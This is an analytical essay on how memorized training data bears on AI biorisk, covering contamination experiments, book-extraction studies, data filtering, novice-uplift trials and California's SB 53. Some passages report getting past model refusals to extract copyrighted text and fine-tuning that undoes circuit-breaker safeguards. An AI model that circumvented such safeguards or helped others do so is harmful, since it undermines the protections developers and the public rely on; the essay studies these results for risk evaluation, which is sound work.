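When a model has to write out its answer, it has no options to recognize, and the answer may have to run to hundreds of words. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied how memorization works for written answers in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. Their paper is a later version of *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, which described the experiment with small models trained on copies of the MATH benchmark. They trained a separate model for each combination of five model sizes and nine levels of contamination, from zero to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems.

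Scores stayed low with up to about 10 copies of the test in the training data and rose sharply to near their ceiling at about 100. The team then changed only the wording of the problems and, separately, only the numbers. In both cases the contaminated models did no better than models that had never seen the test, which scored about zero.

These models had stored correct and complete solutions that were useless to anyone who did not have the original wording. It is as if a model could recite a bread recipe when given its opening line but could not explain how to make the loaf when asked. By contrast, when Li, Hu and colleagues reworded questions that GPT-4 Turbo had answered correctly, it still got about 88% of them right. Larger models may store information in a form that depends less on wording, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to size alone.

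Long passages are harder to recite than short ones, because the model has to get every part right. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the chance of reciting a whole passage is the product of the chances of getting each token right. Schaeffer and colleagues measure the model's uncertainty at each token as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct one. At position t in the solution, they find that this is usually close to

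E + A × t^(−α)

Here E is the uncertainty that never goes away, and A and α describe how the rest shrinks as the model gets further into the text. S is the sum of the uncertainty over all the tokens, and the chance of reciting the passage is e^(−S).

If E is 0.01 and the rest is negligible, the chance of reciting 100 tokens is e^(−1), or 37%, and the chance of reciting 400 tokens is e^(−4), or about 2%. If E is close to zero, the result depends on α. When α is 1 or less, the total loss keeps growing with length, so the model will fail to recite a long enough passage. When α is greater than 1, the total loss levels off, so the model has a fixed chance of reciting the passage however long it is. The team calls this "deterministic lock-in" and found it in heavily contaminated models.

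Recitation also depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, and at higher temperatures it picks others more often. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination, but reduced those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. With the same change, the largest model with 316 copies in its training data lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

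Benchmark designers can detect memorized answers by their sensitivity to temperature. But a user who controls the temperature can set it to 0, so an assessment of misuse by such a user should use the setting at which the model recites best.

The models in the study were so small that they could do hardly any mathematics on their own. A large commercial model may recall part of a solution and work out the rest, but these experiments could not show this. Training the study's models further on fresh text weakened the effect of the leaked problems, so an assessor should test the version of a model that people will use.

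### How much text can commercial models reproduce?

Researchers have measured long recitations mostly with novels, because of copyright lawsuits. *Extracting books from production language models* tested four commercial models by giving them the opening of a book, asking them to continue it word for word, and repeatedly asking for more. It then measured how much of the book appeared in the output in long, nearly exact passages. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel, from one run per model in August and September 2025.

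| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Attempts needed to get past refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its 4% figure reflects refusals at least as much as memorization. The researchers used different settings for each model and warn against using the figures to rank them.

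Harry Potter is also an extreme case. The team tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% of the text or less. Few laboratory protocols can appear in training data as often as a best-selling novel, so a model that can recite the novel may have memorized only scattered pieces of a protocol.

The usual way of measuring recall can miss a lot of memorized text. The standard test gives a model 50 tokens of a known text and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example using *The Great Gatsby*. When the largest Llama 2 model always chose the most probable next token, it reproduced 7.2% of the passages tested. The extraction rate rose to 20.9% when the researchers instead calculated how likely the model was to produce each passage if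 its choices were partly random. A user who keeps asking may therefore get a passage that did not appear on the first attempt.

None of these figures measures whether a recited procedure would work. A nearly exact match can still get an important detail wrong, such as giving a recipe's oven temperature as 150°C instead of 250°C. Matching the wording can also be too strict, since "leave the dough for 4 hours" gives the baker the same instruction as "rest the dough for 4 hours".

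A more useful measure would have an expert mark each step as right or wrong. Suppose a model gets each of the recipe's 20 steps right 95% of the time, and errors in different steps are independent. It will recall the whole recipe correctly only 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. These figures are only a rough guide, because a wrong flour might ruin the loaf but a wrong garnish wouldn't matter.

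The errors also matter less if the user can find them. A rival who asks for the recipe ten times and gets "4 hours" in nine of the answers can discard the tenth, but repetition won't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. A professional baker might notice an absurd quantity of salt, but a beginner couldn't tell a recalled step from one the model made up to fill a gap. An assessor who reports that a model "knows" a procedure should therefore say how many steps were wrong and whether the intended user could have corrected them.

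### What happens when the source text is missing

All of these checks examine a finished model. To find out whether stored text causes a capability, researchers have to change the training data and see what the model can no longer do. O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind, in which they removed documents about dual-use biology (research that could be used for harm as well as good). They presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

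The team also tried a looser filter than the strict one described earlier. In the last part of training, a second program reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The team trained each model on 550 billion tokens in total, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

To check that the test measured knowledge, the team then showed three other models the answer options from WMDP-Bio without the questions. The models chose the right option 50% to 55% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. All three got the same 405 questions right, so the team set those aside as guessable and kept the remaining 868 as a more robust test.

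| Training data | All questions | Guessable questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strict filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Looser filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

On the robust questions, the unfiltered model scored 18.2 points above chance, and the strict filter removed 8.5 of those points. The filtered models also did worse on the guessable questions, perhaps because spotting an implausible option requires some knowledge of biology. The clearest result came from 1,076 questions on which the team never showed the model the options together and instead compared the probability it assigned to each answer. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% on these, and the filtered models scored about 25%, the level of chance.

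The filter might have lowered scores simply by removing examples of biology exams, which would leave the models with less practice at multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the one with the looser filter extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. They first used the strict filter's list of terms to discard any documents that might teach the missing biology. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust questions, but the gap between them stayed at almost 10 points, so lack of practice with the format doesn't explain it.

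A model's score can also rise without any gain in true knowledge. The team trained some filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false. They expected this to suppress the knowledge further, but it often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions.

### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

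A model that fails a test may lack the information, or it may have it and not produce it. Further training helps distinguish these cases because it tends to restore hidden knowledge quickly. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models that had learned from the full data and then received a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text soon made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

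The team also retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this retraining for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. The authors accept that this is not much training in absolute terms, and that someone able to retrain a model could probably continue for longer. They think collecting good material would be harder, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

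Yet the filtered models could still answer questions about a biology paper when its abstract was in the prompt. Filtering removed the memorized material but left the models able to understand such material when someone supplied it.

This is good evidence that stored text can produce the capability that a knowledge test detects. If the unfiltered model had reached its correct answers mainly through general reasoning, removing the documents would have made little difference.

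The evidence covers facts better than procedures, because the models answered multiple-choice questions and were not asked to write a protocol or rescue a failed experiment. The models were also weak by current standards, and a stronger one might work out some missing facts from the biology that the filter left in. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts because these come from a small number of documents. Training models without toxic text did not reliably make them harder to misuse, and the researchers' explanation is that producing toxic text takes no precise knowledge.

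A comparison of larger models was less encouraging. OpenAI reduced the biology-related data used to train gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, but not the data used to train o4-mini, which has similar general abilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) says that o4-mini should therefore have done better on biology tests, and concludes that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins". This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the two models may differ in other ways and OpenAI removed only some of the biology data.

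### Biological models can fill in what was left out

Some models train on biological sequences such as DNA instead of ordinary text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out sequences from a group of viruses as a precaution. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) examined Evo 2 in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. Their evaluation framework, BioRiskEval, tests whether someone could recover the abilities that the omission was meant to prevent.

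A small amount of retraining was sometimes enough. Training on some of the missing material also improved the model's predictions for close relatives that were still left out, though the effect was much weaker for more distant ones. The team then looked for useful information in the original model, before any retraining, by fitting a simple statistical formula to its internal numbers. Some of the resulting predictions were about as accurate as those from a comparison model trained on unfiltered data.

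The result may differ from the text experiment's because the two kinds of model acquire their abilities differently. A fact about a laboratory technique appears in particular documents, and a model that never sees them may have no way to infer it. But related biological sequences share patterns, so a model can learn something about sequences left out of its training data from those that remain.

The recovered abilities were modest. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that for one of the tasks, the model's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with measured effects, on a scale from 0 to 1. They consider this far too low for reliable misuse. Still, a developer who shows that a sequence model never trained on certain data has not shown that it lacks the related ability. The developer would need to test for that ability directly,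 including after retraining if the model can be downloaded.

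## Does recalling public information help a novice more than a search engine does?

Most of the text a model memorizes was already on the internet. A critic can therefore accept that a model recites a hazardous procedure correctly but deny that this makes anyone more dangerous, since an attacker could have looked the procedure up. This is the strongest objection to counting recall as a dangerous capability, and some AI laws exclude public information for a similar reason.

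The public-information objection is easy to confuse with the contamination objection. Critics who raise contamination think the model lacks the ability its score suggests, while critics who point out that the information is public accept the score but think the risk is not new. Suppose a model can recall 74 of the 100 details of the bakery's secret recipe, and the bakery then prints the recipe in a newspaper. The model's score is still accurate, but the rival baker can now get the recipe from the newspaper instead.

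The objection that a test score is contaminated and the objection that the model adds nothing to public information call for different evidence. A tester can address the first with a clean score, meaning one the model didn't get by memorizing the answers. Addressing the second requires comparing people who use the model with people who use a search engine. Either objection can be right when the other is wrong. A model that reasoned its way to every answer would have a clean score but would add little if the same answers were on the first page of search results. A model that memorized a baking website that has since closed might understand nothing about bread and still give a rival baker information that no search would find.

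ProtocolQA, a common biology test, measures whether a model can find errors that the test writers put into published laboratory protocols. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that an attacker could simply get the correct protocol, so a model could earn a high score without cheating and still not be much use to that attacker.

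### What a model adds to a search

An attacker doesn't necessarily have a piece of information just because it is on the internet. Suppose a beginner wants to bake a loaf whose recipe is public but scattered. The choice of flour is in an interview with the baker, the rising time is in a Danish cookbook, six people on a forum disagree about the oven temperature, and a reader's comment corrects the amount of salt. With a search engine, the beginner has to know what to look for, read Danish, decide which forum post to believe, notice the correction, and put the steps in order. A model trained on all these pages may give the whole recipe in one answer, and the beginner can then ask what an unfamiliar word means or why the dough is sticking.

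Small advantages at each step can compound. If a beginner needs five pieces of a recipe and gets each one right 80% of the time with a search engine, the chance of getting all five right is 33% (0.8 to the power of 5). With a model that gets each piece right 95% of the time, the chance is 77%, even though none of the five pieces was secret.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that large language models (LLMs) may help a novice more than a search engine does, because the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information and a website can't help someone who gets stuck in the middle of an unfamiliar process. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons,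 which is that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgment a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a plan.

Only part of this help is recall. A model can find and select information from memory alone, because training has already gathered the pages, and the version that appeared most often in training may be the right one. Explaining why this particular dough is sticking takes more than recall, unless someone has written about the same problem. Evidence that a model only recites would therefore weaken the argument about coaching but not the argument about finding and selecting.

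Recall can also leave the user worse off than a search would. A model might blend the six forum posts into one wrong oven temperature and state it confidently, while someone reading the forum would at least see that people disagree.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Uplift depends on what the comparison group has. Suppose half of beginners using a new model can write out a correct recipe for the scattered loaf. The table compares that 50% with three invented baselines.

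| What the comparison group has | Its success rate | Gain from the new model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2% | 48 points | 25 |
| A search engine | 20% | 30 points | 2.5 |
| An older public model | 40% | 10 points | 1.25 |

The new model is equally good in all three rows. Comparing it with no tools credits it with everything a library could have supplied, so the public-information objection to that comparison is correct. The search engine is the fair baseline for measuring what language models in general have added to the danger, while the older model is the fair one for deciding whether to release one more model, provided that attackers can get the older one. If both models memorized the same pages equally well, recall explains none of the new model's 10-point lead over the older one.

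Reflection, which makes open-weight models (models that anyone can download), uses other open-weight models as its baseline for judging risk. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its Beam model scored 48.5% on a molecular biology test, where a score of 33% already exceeds the median expert's. The open-weight model Kimi K3 scored higher, at 59.3%. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning no material change compared with similar open-weight models.

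Developers who compare each new model only with the previous one can miss a large total increase. Suppose people succeed 20% of the time with a search engine, the first model raises that rate by a quarter, and each later model raises it by a quarter again. After four releases the rate is 49%, almost two and a half times the rate with a search engine, although no single increase looked important.

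Ratios can mislead too. Ho and Berg noticed that in one of its trials, Anthropic had set a threshold of five times the internet-only group's score. That group scored 25%, so a model would have to raise scores to 125% to cross the threshold. Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%.

### Trials with questions and plans

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, covers knowledge that a search does not easily supply. It has 322 questions, some with images, about practical virology lab work, especially experiments that have gone wrong. A test-taker gets credit for a question only by choosing every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Ho and Berg report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored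 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test.

The experts had both a search engine and years of training, so the model did more than an ordinary search could. But the VCT is a poor test of whether recalling *public* information helps, because SecureBio tried to write questions whose answers were not online. A model might answer them by combining scattered remarks it had memorized, or by reasoning, and the score doesn't show which. The test also favors models over searchers by design. An attacker would also need many ordinary facts, and a search engine would do better on those.

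Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how much language models help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. They recruited 57 novices for eight sets of tasks. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, alternating between using only the internet and using leading models from 2025. The other 47, who could program, each did longer tasks under just one of these conditions.

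On the VCT, the novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with the models, while experts without models scored 22.2%. The experts could search the same internet as the novices but scored more than four times as high as novices without models, so access to public information was not enough to close the gap between the two groups. However, the comparison included only ten novices, and some of the study's participants had experience testing language models.

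Across all the tasks, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. It multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. This overstates the gain, because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure and so grow faster than accuracy does.

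In Zhang and colleagues' study, models failed to help on only one set of tasks, a long virology problem for which participants were given the published paper behind it. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%, which was not a meaningful difference. The researchers suspect this is because participants no longer had to find the right literature, only read it. If so, much of a model's value to a novice may lie in producing the right information from a huge literature, which recall can do.

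This evidence is suggestive but weak. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and the models refused some requests. The participants were also given the paper, while the models had to find suitable literature.

Other results from the same study suggest that coaching mattered more. Zhang and colleagues used language models to analyze the participants' written answers, and estimated that access to models made correcting a major error 37 percentage points more common. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 6 to 67 points. They found no significant change in how often participants did independent research, and concluded that correcting errors may explain the improvement better than gathering information.

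A trial designed to isolate recall would need more than two groups. One could use a search engine, another could have a search engine and a folder of the right documents, and a third could use a model. If the folder group did as well as the model group, the model helped mainly by finding and selecting information. A fourth group could use a filtered model like those of O'Brien and colleagues, to show what coaching achieves without recall. None of the trials described here had all these groups.

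In Anthropic's 2025 trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefense experts graded the plans. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to Anthropic, people with the Claude 4 models scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer mistakes that would have ruined the plan. Gupta and colleagues list the score ratios as 2.53 and 1.70 for the two models tested.

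Anthropic contrasts this with a similar experiment from 2023, in which plans made with language models were not significantly better than plans made with the internet alone. The newer result is harder to assess because Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of participants. The result also can't show where the improvement came from. Claude might have raised a score by reciting a well-known list of steps, or by criticizing a participant's draft.

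Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger planning trial for Amazon, using one of the company's unreleased models. The 527 participants were non-experts, most of whom had taken at least one relevant college course. Some planned with a search engine, some planned with the model, and others wrote a plan without the model and then used it to revise their work. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

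The researchers counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. They found material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. Because the standard was strict, the model may have helped somewhat with those three without meeting it. After Amazon added safeguards, the team repeated the test and the model no longer crossed the threshold.

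The trial also provides some of the best support for the public-information objection. Experts judged the model's instructions to be at least as good as an expert's in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans improved enough to count. Good instructions evidently do not guarantee that people do much better than with a search engine. Grading only the model's answers would have made the two kinds of weapon look equally worrying.

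### Hands-on skill, equipment and materials

Sceptics reply that even perfect instructions leave most of the work undone. Ho and Berg describe two versions of this argument. The first is that the work requires tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words, especially physical skills learned by practice, such as a baker's feel for dough. The second is that it requires infrastructure. Virologists point out that a well-equipped laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Those more worried about the risk answer that many people already have access to one.

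These barriers reduce the danger from a search engine as well as from a model. In the earlier example, 20% of beginners could write out the correct recipe with a search engine and 50% could with the new model. If only one in ten beginners with a correct recipe can bake the loaf, 2% succeed with the search engine and 5% with the model. Beginners are still 2.5 times as likely to succeed with the model, but the gain shrinks from 30 percentage points to 3. The sceptics' argument is therefore a better reason to expect few successes than to think that the model makes no difference.

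Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They write that a supervised beginner can learn manual techniques in days, whereas diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They also distinguish bodily skill from expert judgment that is hard to find but that someone could write down or already has. A model can't pass on muscle memory, but it may well have memorized an obscure forum post in which an expert explained a trick.

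Jia and colleagues, writing for SecureBio, also say that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Much of their case depends on this claim, but outsiders can't easily check it because a full description of the path would be hazardous.

Trials in real laboratories test the argument more directly. Anthropic ran a small trial in 2024 with eight people and basic protocols. Access to Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group. This suggests that hands-on skill is less of a barrier to simple work than many had assumed. The trial is weak evidence about uplift, because people who already succeed have little room to improve.

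*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, the 153-participant trial that CSIS cites. The research organization Active Site ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless stand-in and had to choose their own methods and select materials from the laboratory's stock.

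Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not significant. Growing cells had the highest success rate of the core tasks. In the group with models, 68.8% of people succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, a difference just short of significance (P = 0.059). The group with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked within the tasks.

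The main result can't rule out a sizeable effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks proved much harder. They calculate that if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

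According to Hong and colleagues, participants got step-by-step instructions from the models for growing cells, a routine procedure that many public sources describe. They had more trouble with a task that involved joining pieces of DNA, because the model had to analyze particular sequences and recommend the right pieces, and no memorized protocol could have contained that answer. This fits the idea that the models were better at passing on documented procedures than at solving new problems, though the tasks also differed in how much manual skill they required.

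Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations to see what had gone wrong with the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them finished the task. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones, so the low completion rate didn't show that most had failed at the bench. The reviewers found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. If all 12 who succeeded were among these 29, 41% of the people with a workable plan completed the task.

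Bad advice from the models and inexperience therefore both contributed to participants' failures. Some people who chose the wrong DNA might have failed even with the right DNA, so 41% is an upper estimate of how many novices could do the bench work. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle poorly written questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift.

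Hong and colleagues also left out two of the sceptics' main barriers. Their participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or set anything up. This probably made success easier in both groups, so the success rates are weak evidence of how an attacker starting from nothing would do.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of access to a model, but very few of their participants had much experience.

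Both Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also kept AI-written summaries out of the internet-only groups' search results. This was necessary for a clean comparison, but it made the search engines in these trials more limited than the ones most people now use.

### Do high scores mean more than they did in 2025?

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI developers in June 2025. They concluded that a model that does poorly on the public benchmarks probably adds little risk, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous". Li and colleagues had made the same point about WMDP. Ho and Berg considered the VCT more informative because it asks about practical know-how, while many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. But they doubted that success on multiple-choice questions would translate into help for real attackers. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in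 strengthening its safeguards, since nobody could rule out the danger.

Low scores on biology benchmarks are still reassuring, but the leading models rarely get them any more. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, one of the leaders of the Active Site trial writes that developers used to rule out risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on these benchmarks. Models now beat the experts on most of them, so developers can no longer rule out risk this way.

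The trials of 2026 support Ho and Berg's caution about high scores. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Yet participants in the Active Site trial who could use o3 and several other strong models completed the core tasks no more often than those with only the internet. Even on written tests, users don't get the full benefit of a model's ability. On a molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues found that models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%.

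Later evidence makes high scores somewhat more worrying than they were in 2025, but it doesn't settle what they mean. The models' errors held novices back in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models make fewer. The METR author also warns that a trial may understate what models can do for people outside it, who have longer to learn how to use them. For example, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. But the author also notes that the result surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk.

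The METR author would like laboratory trials about twice a year, to check what the benchmark scores mean. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. So anyone judging a new model will usually have benchmark scores for it, but laboratory results only for earlier models.

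## How do laws and company safety policies treat hazardous information that is already public?

California has written a version of the public-information objection into law. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it excludes risks from information that people could find without AI. OpenAI's safety policy instead compares what a novice could do with the model to what the same novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. A model whose hazardous knowledge is all memorized could therefore fall outside California's definition and still cross OpenAI's threshold.

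### What California's law leaves out

SB 53 applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a material and foreseeable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and that the developer's work on a frontier model will have contributed materially to the harm. The incident must also involve the model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

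The law then excludes risks from information in a model's answers if the public could also get it, "in a substantially similar form", from somewhere that is not itself a foundation model. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, whatever its size. So a developer would have to find the information in a source such as a book or website to use the exclusion, not just in the answers of a rival's chatbot.

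The exclusion depends on whether the information is public, not on how the model got it. It applies to a recipe that a newspaper has printed, even if the model worked the recipe out by reasoning, but not to one the model memorized from a bakery's private notebook.

The exclusion matters because most of the law's duties depend on the definition. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their assessments of those risks when they release a model. Developers must also report any harm from a catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If someone caused a disaster with a public procedure that a model had recited, the developer could argue that the exclusion applied and that it did not have to report the disaster as harm from a catastrophic risk. But SB 53 does not forbid anyone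 to release a dangerous model, so the exclusion mainly affects what companies must disclose.

### How the exclusion got into the law

SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, also excluded harms from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. *My takes on SB 1047*, an online commentary, describes the bill as excluding all publicly accessible information. A reader replied that the exclusion was narrower, because a developer could still have been liable for harms from public information that an ordinary person could not reasonably get.

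SB 53 had no such exclusion in July 2025, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that month. The analysis reprints a letter from a coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce. The coalition complained that the bill covered risks that computers and the internet already pose, and asked for exclusions that included "publicly available data." It also quoted the expert group that Newsom had convened after his veto. The group had recommended focusing on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines.

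The Assembly amended the bill on September 5, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). In an updated analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the new exclusion among changes made to address opponents' concerns. At the committee's September 11 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he had worked with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. A representative of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the amendments resulted from negotiations with both. Industry had therefore asked for an exclusion of this kind, but these records don't show who proposed the final wording.

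SB 1047 referred to what an ordinary person could reasonably access, so a procedure in a rare technical journal might still have counted as dangerous. SB 53 drops this standard, which could matter for obscure information. It instead requires the public version to be in a substantially similar form, so its exclusion for public information may be narrower when a model has reorganized or improved what it found.

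### Applying the wording to three recipes

Suppose a model recites a page from a baking website word for word, and the page is still online. This is both the purest case of memorization and the clearest case for the exclusion, because the public version is identical.

Even in this example, small changes make it less clear how the law applies. The site may have closed since the model was trained, and the law does not specify when the information must be accessible. The page may be in a journal that charges for access, which a court might reasonably treat as public because anyone can buy it. Or the page may be in Danish while the model answers in English. A court might reasonably treat the translation as similar in form, but it gives readers who know no Danish information they could not read in the original.

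Suppose the model assembles a recipe from twenty public sources, none of which contains more than one step. Every step is public, but the whole recipe isn't available anywhere in a similar form. The law refers to "a source", which slightly favors looking for the whole recipe in one place, although lawyers often read a singular noun in a statute as including the plural.

The committee's September analysis gives only limited support for treating assembled procedures as covered by the law. It contrasts a search engine, which can direct someone to information about dangerous pathogens, with a frontier model that can "synthesize that information" and guide the user. But nearly the same passage appeared in the July analysis, before the exclusion existed, so it wasn't written to explain the exclusion. Its example, a previously unknown pathogen, also goes well beyond putting public steps in order.

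A recipe assembled from twenty sources therefore probably falls outside the exclusion if finding, choosing and ordering the steps was the hard part. The developer would have a much better argument that the exclusion applies if those sources were twenty pages of one online manual.

In the last case, a public bread recipe has 20 steps, and one wrongly gives the oven temperature as 150°C. The model corrects this to 250°C. The two versions have nearly the same wording, but the correction lets a baker make bread instead of the pale, raw loaf that the public version produces.

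The case for the exclusion is weak if the model worked out the correction and nobody had published it, because the valuable information isn't public. If the model memorized the correction from a reader's comment under the recipe, both pieces are public and the model only combined them, as with the twenty sources. The law doesn't specify whether a court should judge similarity by wording or by what a person could do with the result. For a weapon, judging by what a person could do makes more sense, since a small correction could turn a failed procedure into a working one.

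Even when the exclusion doesn't apply, public availability can matter, because the model must provide expert-level assistance and the developer's work on it must contribute materially to the harm. A developer could argue that a model reciting one step from a school textbook meets neither condition. If a model recites a public page and then coaches the user through a failed attempt, the exclusion covers the recited information, but it is hard to see how it would cover the new advice.

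These questions may stay open for some time. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law does not require it to do the same for the definition of catastrophic risk.

A developer may also be able to rely on the exclusion without saying so. The July version of the bill would have required companies to describe how they exempted any models from their safety protocols for posing no material catastrophic risk, but the final law's list of required topics does not include this. A developer that does explain its use of the exclusion can redact details for public safety, which would be sensible if the explanation pointed readers to a hazardous document. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as safety allows, and keep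 the unredacted version for five years.

### False statements about catastrophic risk

SB 53 also forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage it. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

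The exception was also added in September. In July, the business coalition had asked for the ban to cover only intentionally false statements, or at least only intentionally or recklessly false ones. The final version protects developers less than that, because it doesn't cover a company that honestly but unreasonably believes a false statement.

Suppose a developer announces that its model has no hazardous knowledge beyond what is public. The exception should protect the developer if it had experts compare the model's answers with published sources and they missed one unpublished detail. A developer that assumed without checking that all its training data was public would have a weaker defense. OpenAI, for instance, lists information from partners among its sources of training data, so a model could memorize something that was never on the internet.

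A claim that a model "poses no catastrophic risk" is harder to judge. It might be true under the law's definition even if the model can recite a dangerous public procedure, but most readers would not know about the exclusion for public information and would take the claim more broadly. Courts would have to decide whether that makes the claim misleading.

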